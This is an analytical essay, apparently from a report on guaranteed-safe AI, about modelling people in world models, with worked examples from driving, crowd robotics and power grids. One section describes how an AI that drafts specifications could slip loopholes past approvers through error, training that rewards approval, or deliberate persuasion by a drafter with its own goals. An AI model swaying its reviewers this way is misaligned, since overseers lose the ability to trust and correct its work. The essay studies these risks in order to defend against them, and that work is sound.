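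Most human behaviour cannot be modelled at levels 4 and 5, since nobody can derive a decision to cross the road from the laws of physics. Designers can therefore mix levels, for example by combining a level 4 model of a car's brakes with a level 2 model of pedestrians. A proof that the car never hits anyone would then depend on the level 2 model, however rigorous the rest was. A nondeterministic set can avoid this weakness if it includes every movement a human body can make, because it then depends on physical limits rather than psychology.

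Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They argue that the most worrying AI systems could reliably carry out complicated plans, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough to model. But such an AI might predict people with a neural network that nobody can audit. If it succeeded, engineers would know that an accurate model exists but would not have one they could check.

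### Four ways to represent a person

World models can represent people in at least four ways, which designers can also combine.

| Representation | What it assumes | What a proof can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of allowed behaviours | Everything people really do is in the set | Safety whatever people do within the set | A wide set paralyses the system, and a narrow one omits something people do |
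| Probability distribution | The likelihoods are right | A limit on the probability of harm | The real frequencies are different, or they change |
| Players in a game | People have known goals and respond sensibly | Safety if everyone plays as predicted | People are distracted or mistaken, or want something else |
| Learned neural component | New encounters resemble the recorded ones | Usually a statistical limit on prediction errors | People meet the system in new conditions, or change their behaviour because of it |

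The choice also affects how much a solver can learn about people. In the 2022 architecture, the solver was to get information only from the world model and the requirements. A list of possible movements would contain almost no information about what people want or believe. But Dalrymple's early list of modelling languages to unify includes games and large language models. A language model inside the world model would give the solver a detailed model of people to use throughout its search, even if the solver had never been trained on human writing.

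### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian who is standing at the kerb. If the pedestrian steps out, the car begins to brake after a delay of 0.2 seconds, and then slows at 7 m/s² (its speed falls by 7 metres per second every second). From a speed of v, it needs this distance to stop:

0.2v + v²/14

If the pedestrian may step out at any moment, this distance must never exceed d, the distance to the pedestrian. The highest safe speed is therefore

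v = √(1.96 + 14d) − 1.4

This gives a permitted speed of 10.5 m/s at 10 metres, 7.1 m/s at 5 metres and 2.6 m/s at 1 metre. The permitted speed approaches zero as the distance does, so the car is provably safe but can't drive past anyone standing at the kerb.

Engineers can shrink the set by adding facts about people. Suppose the pedestrian stands 3 metres from the car's path and never moves faster than 2 m/s, so they need at least 1.5 seconds to reach it. A car 4 metres long is then safe if, at every moment, it can either stop before the crossing point or clear it within 1.5 seconds. At a constant speed, this requires

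0.2v + v²/14 ≤ 1.5v − 4

which is true for speeds between 3.9 and 14.3 m/s. (A slower car fails because it takes too long to clear the point.) But a pedestrian who runs at 3 m/s arrives after one second, and then no constant speed meets the condition. The proof remains correct for the model, but it doesn't cover the runner.

If the world model gives the probability that a pedestrian will step out, the car does not have to prepare for every step-out. At 10 m/s, the car needs 9.1 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time for anyone who steps out less than 0.91 seconds before it would reach them. Suppose the model gives a one-in-a-million chance of a step-out in each second, and the specification allows a one-in-a-million risk per pedestrian passed. The risk is 0.91 in a million, which is within the limit, so the car can keep its speed. If it passes 100 pedestrians a day, it should meet one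 unavoidable step-out about every 30 years.

If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 per second, perhaps because the road runs past a school, the car should meet about three a year. The proof is still valid and would pass a proof checker again.

The designers could instead let the model include every probability up to 1 in 10,000. But the 0.2-second delay alone would then create a risk of 1 in 50,000 at any speed, which is 20 times the limit. This caution would leave the car stuck at the kerb again, which is the problem the probability was supposed to solve.

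For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a main system with detailed models of people, including their preferences, and a backup that makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The backup must take over as soon as the street stops resembling the model, before anybody steps out, because a car travelling at 10 m/s can't stop in time for a pedestrian 5 metres away.

### Assuming only reasonable behaviour

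Human drivers would face the same paralysis if they prepared for everything others might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases its approach on the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to allow for reasonable mistakes by others but not for every conceivable one. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others can't stop them all from hitting it.

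The model formalises five rules:

1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Give way to a driver who wrongly takes your right of way.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any accident that you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

For the first rule, the rear car must keep at least this distance from the car in front:

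d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate by up to a in the meantime, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most c. (If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.)

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The required distance is 29 metres. If the front car can actually brake at 10 m/s², the rear car needs 34 metres, so a car that follows the rule may crash. An infinite c allows for a front car that stops instantly, and raises the required distance to 54 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a very high c makes the model more accurate but the driving extremely defensive, which prevents a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose such values.

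The choice of c puts a judgement about acceptable risk inside the world model. Whoever sets c decides which behaviour the car must allow for and who bears the risk of any other behaviour. Approvers who examined only the specification would miss that decision.

The model allows strong proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised it in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, leaving the cars' control choices nondeterministic, and proved that no collisions occur along the direction of travel. The project also turned the model into code, with monitors that measure how well simulated driving agrees with the model.

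### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot in a crowd can get stuck even when it uses probabilities to predict people's movements. Suppose it predicts that each nearby person has a 30% chance of blocking its path, independently of the others. The chance that the path stays clear is 17% with five people and 3% with ten. If the robot requires a high chance of a clear path, it stops or makes a strange detour that may be unsafe.

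Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, attribute it to modelling the robot and the people independently. They cite a six-month cafeteria study in which a robot that used such a model halted frequently and was three times less safe. More confident forecasts of each person's path do not solve the problem, because gaps in a dense crowd often open only when people make room for someone who keeps walking.

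The proposed remedy is to model cooperation. The robot considers combinations of paths for itself and the people around it. It scores each combination by how likely the individual paths are, then multiplies the score by a factor close to 0 if the robot and a person would collide and close to 1 if they would stay apart. The robot follows its own path from the highest-scoring combination, on the assumption that people will adjust their paths a little.

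This works only if people do adjust, and simulations can exaggerate how much they will. Trautman and Patel report that two other planners had no collisions in simulation, but both were unsafe in 17% of runs on data from real pedestrians. They attribute the difference to simulated people giving way too easily. However, the recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot, so the second test may have been too harsh.

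Later work has reduced the problem without removing the trade-off. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) cut freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios by predicting where pedestrians would block the robot and steering around those areas. The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) had no collisions in 300 trials, but it tended to wait for people to clear, so the share of trials in which it ran out of time rose from 7% to 59% as crowds became denser. Its baseline, which considered only people's current positions, succeeded in 78% of trials in sparse crowds and 18% in dense ones, where most of its failures were collisions. Neither Frozone nor the MPPI planner came with a formal proof of safety.

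Game theory takes the idea of cooperation further by giving people goals. Suppose a pedestrian gains 5 points by crossing before a car and loses 5,000 if it hits them. Crossing first is worthwhile if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 1,000. A car proven to stop almost every time would therefore encourage people to step out in front of it. A game can predict this, but a forecast based on how pedestrians behave around human drivers would miss it. The game will still be wrong about people who aren't weighing gains and losses, such as a child chasing a ball.

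A world model can also represent a person as the AI's partner in a cooperative game. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and an AI share the same goal but only the human knows what it is. The AI has to learn the goal from the human's behaviour and feedback, and a verifier could check that the AI benefits the human. But the world model must then include assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, and a mistake in those assumptions could lead the AI to pursue the wrong goal. Engineers face the same problem when they infer a grid operator's goals from the operator's corrections.

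### Guarantees for learned predictions

Conformal prediction lets engineers attach a statistical guarantee to a neural network's forecasts of people's movements without understanding the network. They record how far people's actual paths strayed from the forecasts, then choose a radius that covers the required share of those errors. With 1,000 recorded encounters and a target of 90%, the standard method sets the radius to the 901st smallest error. A car that stays outside this radius around every forecast position has at least a 90% chance of avoiding the person.

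The guarantee assumes that the next encounter happens under the same conditions as the recorded ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms that could break this assumption. *CoCoNav* (2026) updates its error limits while a robot moves through a crowd, because people become easier or harder to predict as their surroundings change. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) points out that the robot can also cause the change. When it adjusts its behaviour to allow for uncertainty, the people around it respond, and the earlier data no longer describe them.

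Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, developed a method for this problem. They simulated five-second encounters between a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, and used a forecast that deliberately ignored this reaction. After each round of 1,000 runs, their method measured the forecast errors and chose a new radius and a new plan for the car. Because the new plan would change the pedestrian's path, the new radius had to satisfy

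r_new = q + κ|r_new − r_old|

Here q is the radius that the latest measurements support, and κ limits how much the pedestrian's path can change when the radius changes. If the old radius is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 metres. Reducing the radius straight to 0.8 metres would leave no allowance for the pedestrian's reaction.

With this allowance, the pedestrian stayed within the predicted zone at the target rate of 90%, and the radius settled at about 0.78 metres. Two methods that never updated their measurements used a radius of about 0.54 metres, and the pedestrian left the zone in nearly every run. A method that updated its measurements but made no allowance also did very badly at first, then recovered. The guarantee fails when the pedestrian leaves the zone, even if there is no collision.

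The differences mattered less in a second simulation, where one drone flew among five others. Every method avoided all collisions, apparently because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves and barely changed their behaviour.

The method's guarantee depends on κ. A simulated pedestrian follows known equations, so engineers can calculate a limit on how strongly it reacts. For real pedestrians, they have to estimate that limit, which requires another human model.

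A 90% target is also far too low for driving. Standard conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 recorded encounters to support a risk limit of one in a million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly calculate that showing a fatality risk of one in a billion per hour would take about 30 billion miles of road testing, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

### When people adapt to the system

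If a model has a chance of error of up to ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps weakens to (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is 0.37. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. This weakening was already a problem for the electricity grid, even with a tiny ε, and models of people are likely to be much less accurate.

The real probability of safety may be much higher because most surprises are harmless, but the proof does not cover them. To guarantee a 99% probability of safety over the same 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

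The formula also holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. Suppose a pedestrian is certain to do something unexpected exactly once in 1,000 steps, and is equally likely to do it at any of them. Before the drive begins, the chance of an error at each step is 0.001, but the chance of at least one error is 100%. If engineers know only the average error rate, they can guarantee a probability of safety of only 1 − nε, which is zero here.

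When people adapt to a system, ε rises above the value engineers measured earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and then drive more aggressively around them. If this doubles ε to 0.002, the bound over 1,000 steps falls from 0.37 to 0.14.

A change in the system's own behaviour can also invalidate the model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. Engineers then switch to a new policy, which very occasionally behaves oddly and confuses human drivers. The simulator may not model that reaction, because the old policy never provoked it.

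The more a solver searches for policies that score well on a model, the more likely it is to find ones whose performance the model overestimates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that finds a rarely used shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the route is fast and safe, but only because its data include none of the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data.

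Checking the model regularly also helps. Over 100 steps, an ε of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.90. But splitting a long deployment into short ones reduces the total risk only if the check between them detects that people have changed and stops the system in time.

Designers can also lower ε by modelling a wider range of human behaviour. A model in which a pedestrian may step out at any moment is almost never wrong about pedestrians, but it leaves the car stuck at the kerb.

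### Why worst cases cannot certify advice

The car can stay safe by braking, whatever the pedestrian does. A system that gives advice has no such option, because it affects the world only through people's reactions.

Suppose an AI advises a patient about a medicine, and the world model includes every possible reaction. The patient might follow the advice, ignore it or swallow the whole bottle. Let R be the set of reactions, and let h(r) be 1 if reaction r harms the patient and 0 otherwise. The worst case is

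max over r in R of h(r) = 1

The message does not appear in this expression, so the result is the same for excellent advice, dangerous advice and silence. No limit on harm below 100% can be met.

ARIA's harm formula counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. This gives a different but equally unhelpful result. The worst case is now a patient who swallows the bottle's contents if the AI says anything and is fine if it says nothing, so the AI can pass only by staying silent.

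To distinguish good advice from bad, the world model must describe how people react to the AI's messages. It could include the assumption that patients never take more than the stated dose, or that 95% of them follow a clear instruction. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that defining harmful advice would take a very detailed world model. As an alternative, they consider forbidding advice that the AI itself believes is harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read an AI's beliefs. Their outline of a medical AI includes models of the human body and its environment, but not of how patients respond to what the AI tells them.

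Once the world model contains such a link, the solver can exploit it. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of patients will comply after a calm explanation and 95% after a frightening one. If the specification counts only patients' health, we should expect the solver to choose the frightening one. The same problem can affect the people who approve an AI's draft specifications, since those drafts also work through people's reactions to them.

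## Can an AI that drafts specifications sway the people who approve them?

If approvers accept a faulty specification, the fault affects every later step. The solver and the proof checker both work from the specification, and neither compares it with what people wanted.

### Why a drafter needs to know about people

People's requests are often ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A drafter can write either version as an exact specification, but only the user can confirm which one they meant. To guess well, the drafter has to know what people usually mean by such a phrase.

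An AI that drafts specifications has to explain its formulas to people who may not read the notation, so it must predict what they will understand. It should also foresee their objections, as Dalrymple's elicitors were meant to.

The same knowledge is useful for persuasion. Suppose a drafter can predict which consequences of a rule an engineer would object to, and which of those the engineer would miss without help. It can use these predictions to show the engineer the most helpful examples or to leave them out. Developers can't remove this knowledge without making the drafter much worse at its job, so they have to rely on what they reward it for and on how people check its work.

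### The 59-minute loophole

Suppose the officials responsible for a power grid tell a drafter that nobody should be without power for more than an hour. The drafter proposes that no home should have an outage longer than 60 minutes and describes this as "a one-hour limit on power cuts". The officials see one clear sentence that seems to match their request, and they approve it.

Then, on a cold day, there is too little power. The controller disconnects a district for 59 minutes at a time, with one minute of power in between, the same trick that could defeat the four-hour rule for injuries. By the end of the day, homes there have been without power for 23 hours and 36 minutes (24 × 59 minutes). The proof is still valid because no single outage lasted longer than 60 minutes.

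Let x(t) be 1 if a home has no power during minute t, and 0 if it has power. The drafter's rule is that, for every t,

x(t) + x(t+1) + … + x(t+60) ≤ 60

so a home never goes 61 minutes in a row without power. The officials wanted something closer to

x(t) + x(t+1) + … + x(t+1439) ≤ 60

which limits the total in any 24 hours. The formulas differ only in how many minutes they add up, and "a one-hour limit on power cuts" is a fair description of either.

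People also write rules with gaps like this, but when an AI wrote the rule, the right response depends on what caused the gap.

### Error, selection and deliberate influence

The drafter may simply have made a mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested how well language models write specifications when the accompanying program is wrong. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the stated requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Sometimes a model wrote a specification that matched the faulty program instead, so a verifier would have passed the program. Models more often wrote a specification that the program failed, but that error is less dangerous. A grid drafter could make a similar mistake if it studied an old controller that treated each outage separately and copied that approach into the new rule.

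Selecting drafts for approval can produce the same loophole without any mistake about what people want. Suppose a drafter leaves out the daily limit in 20% of its drafts. Officials approve 80% of these, because they are short, but only 50% of the sound drafts, which are longer and prompt more questions. Each round of training then makes each kind of draft more or less common in proportion to how often officials approved it.

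| Rounds of training | Share of drafts with the loophole | Share of drafts approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 29% | 59% |
| 3 | 51% | 65% |
| 5 | 72% | 72% |

The drafter can sway the officials without representing them or planning to fool them. A company that asks for ten drafts each time and keeps the one its reviewers like best would apply some of the same pressure, even without training. Kumar and Garrabrant described the same audit problem, but here it affects the document on which every later proof depends.

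In a similar study of programming, Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because their human reviewers also relied on simple tests. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the original model's wrong programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. Some of the wrong programs passed every test a reviewer wrote, and they also tended to be harder to read. When the training rewarded correct answers instead, the model misled people far less often. The bugs in the study's code make these numbers a poor guide to ordinary training, but the later experiment with a fixed automated judge makes the mechanism plausible.

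The drafter would deliberately influence the people who approve its specifications only if it had a goal that the loophole served. For example, an AI that wanted the controller to have more freedom might prefer a weak rule and choose its explanation to get the rule approved. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) mention that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit them, though their experiments did not test this.

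Developers can't tell from one specification whether a flaw is an honest mistake, a result of selection, or a deliberate attempt to influence the reviewer, but they might be able to tell from many. Honest mistakes should occur about equally often whoever is reviewing. Selection should produce flaws that cluster where past reviewers were weakest. A drafter deliberately influencing people might write a different formula for an expert than for a novice, even if both made the same request. Developers could test for this by sending the same request many times and changing only the description of the approver. It would be normal for the explanation to change, but developers would need to investigate any change in the formula.

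### How often reviewers miss errors

Engineers often write requirements about time in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the power always returns within an hour". *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand one such language, points out that tools don't protect against misreading, because the software will check a property even if it doesn't mean what the user thinks. *STL* (2023), which reported on experiments that included people with no training in formal methods, concluded that temporal logic specifications are not inherently easy for people to interpret and that experts were overconfident about how easy they are.

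Experts can also read a specification correctly and still overlook what is missing from it. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements shared by two lists. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, without duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because nothing required the result to include the shared elements. Automated checks found this wrong label, two others, and two specifications that copying and pasting had made inconsistent.

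Careful review can do much better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a researcher with experience in the proof language Lean checked 300 reference problems against their descriptions without help from AI. This review found confirmed errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove a theorem exposed an error in one more, for a total of 22 (7.3%). Nobody knows how many errors escaped both methods. The error rate was 9.7% for easy problems and 5.5% for hard ones, so a specification that looks simple, like the 60-minute rule, may still deserve a thorough check.

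A successful proof is little evidence that the specification is adequate. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), two models working together wrote specifications and proof hints that let a verifier pass 98.2% of 110 moderately complex programs, usually within a few attempts. During this process, test cases consistently exposed weak specifications, including some whose programs had already passed verification.

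None of these reviewers faced a drafter that argued for its own work. Research on persuasion gives some idea of what further effect this might have on reviewers.

### Evidence from politics and charity

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, AI systems and people tried to change British participants' views on policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems by 12.9. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI by 21.3 pence.

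The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of human replies, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

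Covert persuasion was much weaker in a field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

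The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. When it raised the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But having few opportunities can't be the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded.

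### How far these results apply to technical review

A drafting AI has the opportunity to persuade that the covert chatbot lacked, because its users come to it to discuss the specification and expect a long explanation. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this situation. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account without saying which. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open argument and five times that of the eight-week covert effort. These ratios are rough because the topics and questions differed, but slanted information seems much more effective when people have asked about the subject.

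Persuasion also fades, but it may need to last only until someone approves the specification. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. By then, a grid could have been running under the faulty rule for months. Because the effect fades, approvers could guard against it by voting again after a delay, without rereading the drafter's arguments.

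On the other hand, a specification has testable consequences, unlike many political opinions. A short program can check whether a day of 59-minute cuts satisfies the 60-minute rule, and eloquence can't change the result. Approvers are also professionals who may have weeks to decide, can consult colleagues and will be responsible for the result. Knowledge of the subject gave only modest protection in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The AI systems' advantage over people was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But knowing about a policy is different from having the tools to test a formula, so this finding may not apply to approvers.

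These experiments support worrying about approvers who mostly read the drafter's explanation, but they provide much less evidence about approvers who test the formula themselves. None of the experiments measured how often an AI can get engineers to approve a flawed specification, so any estimate of that rate would be a guess.

The experiment with human-length replies also suggests an easy precaution. An organisation could limit how long the AI's argument for its own proposal can be, but not the space for examples that people can check.

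### Checking the draft against concrete cases

A counterexample is harder to abuse than an argument. If someone shows the officials a day with 24 cuts of 59 minutes, a program can confirm that the day satisfies the rule, and the officials only have to decide whether they would accept such a day. A useless counterexample wastes their time but can't make the specification worse. The main danger is that the drafter leaves out important cases, so other people and systems should search for them too.

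Lahiri recommends two automatic measures based on examples of correct behaviour. A specification is sound if it accepts every correct example. Its completeness is the share of deliberately spoiled examples that it rejects. Suppose the officials say that a day with one 45-minute cut is acceptable, and a program creates ten spoiled versions of it. If the program only lengthens the cut, to between 90 minutes and six hours, the 60-minute rule rejects all ten and scores 100% for completeness. If four of the ten instead repeat the 45-minute cut every hour, the rule accepts those four and scores 60%. Lahiri warns that the spoiled examples need to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make. For a guaranteed-safe design, they should also resemble whatever a strong solver might exploit.

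Engineers could test the draft by running the solver on it before anyone approves it. They could ask for a controller that satisfies the rule while leaving homes without power for as many total minutes as possible, and the 59-minute pattern would probably appear at once. But someone has to think of counting total minutes, and anyone who had thought of it might already have put it in the rule. A system that predicts what people would disapprove of could suggest other things to count. It would need a human model, but people could check each suggestion as a concrete case.

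Sample trajectories, which are simulated runs of the controller, help when reviewers see the right ones. If the 59-minute pattern appears on 1 simulated day in 200, a random sample of 20 days has only a 10% chance of including it. Reviewers would need about 600 days for a 95% chance. A better method is to sort the days by how much people lose and look at the worst. The runs should also come from the new controller, since the old one may never have had an incentive to use the loophole.

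### Plain language and independent drafters

Most approvers will need a translation of the formula, but an accurate translation may not be enough. "No outage may last longer than 60 minutes" accurately states the drafter's rule, but many readers would take it to mean that nobody loses power for more than an hour a day, even though the rule allows several outages in a day. A translator that has seen the officials' request might obscure this difference. It would be safer to give a separate system only the formula and ask it to describe the worst day the formula permits.

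In the comments on his 2022 post, Dalrymple warned that reading a language model's output can't replace understanding the formal version, because that output is often untrue. This standard is hard to meet if even experts overestimate how well people read temporal logic. Lahiri lists plain-language explanation of formal properties among the field's barely explored areas.

Using two independently built drafters avoids some of the difficulty, because approvers can compare their proposals without judging either drafter's explanation. A program looks for a case that one formula allows and the other forbids, then shows it to the approver, who decides whether it is acceptable. If one drafter wrote the 60-minute rule and the other wrote the daily limit, such a case would be a day of repeated cuts that the rule allows but the limit forbids.

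TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, does this for ordinary code. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different results, and asks the user which results are right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less mentally demanding. The study was small and used benchmark problems much simpler than a power grid, but it measured people's judgement and found a large improvement.

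The method fails when all the drafters make the same mistake. Suppose each of two drafters leaves out the daily limit 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both leave it out only 1% of the time. But if an ambiguous phrase in the request misleads both into omitting the limit 8% of the time, both drafts will have the loophole at least that often, and comparing them won't reveal it. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so some shared mistakes are likely. Giving the drafters different materials could help. At least one should see only the request, because models sometimes copy the errors of an existing program.

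### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can test how well its approvers catch flaws by planting some in specifications. Engineers might change "per day" to "per outage" or delete a condition, then see whether the approvers notice. Suppose they plant 40 flaws and the approvers find 30 of them, along with nine real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 12 real flaws, of which about three remain.

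The assumption that reviewers catch planted and real flaws at the same rate is least reliable when the drafter has been trained on approval, because that training removes the flaws reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. If the nine real flaws that reviewers found are only a quarter of the drafter's real flaws, there are 36 in total and 27 are still undiscovered. Planted flaws should therefore include loopholes that got through review in past projects, not just random changes to symbols.

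Developers must not train the drafter on the results of these tests, because rewarding it for specifications that pass may also teach it the tests' weaknesses. They could instead reward it for finding counterexamples to other systems' drafts, since a program can confirm each one, and keep a separate set of tests that never affects training. Training would then no longer steadily push the drafter towards whatever approvers overlook, though this would not stop a drafter with its own goals.

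### ARIA's tools for review

ARIA's plans include many of these remedies. Ammann wants tools that reveal hidden assumptions, show people counterexamples, and let them move between informal wishes and formal statements. She also wants reviewers to be able to trace where choices came from. With such a record, an official could see that an early draft contained a daily limit and ask why the drafter removed it. In its 2025 call for proposals, ARIA offered £14.2 million for these interfaces and the software behind them. It also asked for ways to inspect sample trajectories and revise specifications after a counterexample.

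HASH, a start-up, leads this part of the programme. It describes two tools: Brunch, for writing and auditing formal documents with AI, and Petrinaut, for drawing and simulating processes in which many things happen at once. The company has also interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, according to ARIA's programme page.

The team's published lessons so far are mostly about communication. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview with the company's leaders, chief executive Dei Vilkinsons says a supply chain that looks like ten steps may have 50 steps and 20 branches, and that different users need to see different amounts of this detail. Much of the important knowledge exists only in people's heads. His colleague Ciaran Morinan adds that it can take a while to discover that two people mean completely different things by "specification". The interview is useful for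 understanding how gaps arise, but it gives no figures on how many faulty specifications the tools help people catch.

ARIA said in its call that it would judge the interface teams by other programme teams' reviews of the tools' relevance, usefulness and performance. These reviews can show whether people like a tool, but people can like a tool that makes them too confident. Planted flaws would be a more direct measure, because ARIA could compare how many the same reviewers catch with and without the tool.

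## Can the solver be kept from modelling people if it was trained on human text?

A drafter needs to understand people, but a solver may not, because it can search for a controller or a proof using only equations and limits. However, the strongest solvers are now general AI models that learned from human writing before they were given equations to solve, so they may already model people.

### Three kinds of avoidance

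A design can keep human models out of the solver's knowledge, its inputs or its rewards.

- *Knowledge:* the solver's weights hold nothing about people. (Weights are the numbers that a neural network adjusts in training, and they store what it has learned.)
- *Inputs:* the world model, the specification and anything else the solver reads reveal nothing about people.
- *Rewards:* the solver gains nothing by changing what people think or do.

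A design can achieve one of these without the others. A frontier model that receives anonymous equations and earns rewards only for valid proofs still knows a lot about people. A solver that starts with no such knowledge will acquire some if its developers reward it for winning approval. Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument mostly concerns rewards, and their worries about manipulation and mind crime mostly concern knowledge.

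| Design | Knowledge of people in the weights | Facts about people in the inputs | Reward for affecting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic regulator | None | Penalties that engineers choose | None |
| Dalrymple's 2022 architecture | Little, unless language models suggest the first policies | Whatever the world model and requirements contain | None from reviewers, but possible through people in the world model |
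| Prover trained only on mathematics and computer science | Little | Whatever the task contains | None, if a proof checker alone decides the reward |
| Adapted frontier model (2024 thesis) | A great deal | Whatever the task contains | None from proof checking, but earlier training may have rewarded approval |
| Frontier models from outside (since the pivot) | A great deal | The task, plus anything else users supply | Depends on the company that trains the model |

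Only the regulator comes close to achieving all three, and it can't search for proofs.

### A prover that reads only mathematics

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a prover trained only on mathematics and computer science, which would know less about people than any other solver in the guaranteed-safe literature. It could only add proved facts to a library. They expected its ignorance of the outside world to limit its potential to seek power, which is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about dangers that come from knowledge.

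They also outlined how to train it:

1. A capable AI system indexes the mathematical literature.
2. Language models translate statements from that literature into formal ones.
3. The prover tries to prove the translations, sometimes using the original proof as a sketch.
4. If the prover succeeds and the result helps to prove other things, the translation counts as correct. It then becomes training data for the translator, and the proof becomes training data for the prover.

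This outline leaves a gap, because Dalrymple and colleagues assume that the translator and the prover are both large language models. If the prover began as an ordinary language model, it would already contain information about people before it was trained to prove theorems. To avoid this, developers would have to train it from scratch on selected text.

Even mathematical papers and code contain traces of people, such as thanks to colleagues and comments about users' complaints. Small traces can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

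Since ARIA's pivot to general frontier models, its programme has had no route of its own to a solver that is ignorant of people.

### Filtering out a field of knowledge

Developers can remove some knowledge by filtering the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.42% of the main training set. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the missing material and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

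Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and training either skipped them or replaced them with a placeholder. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

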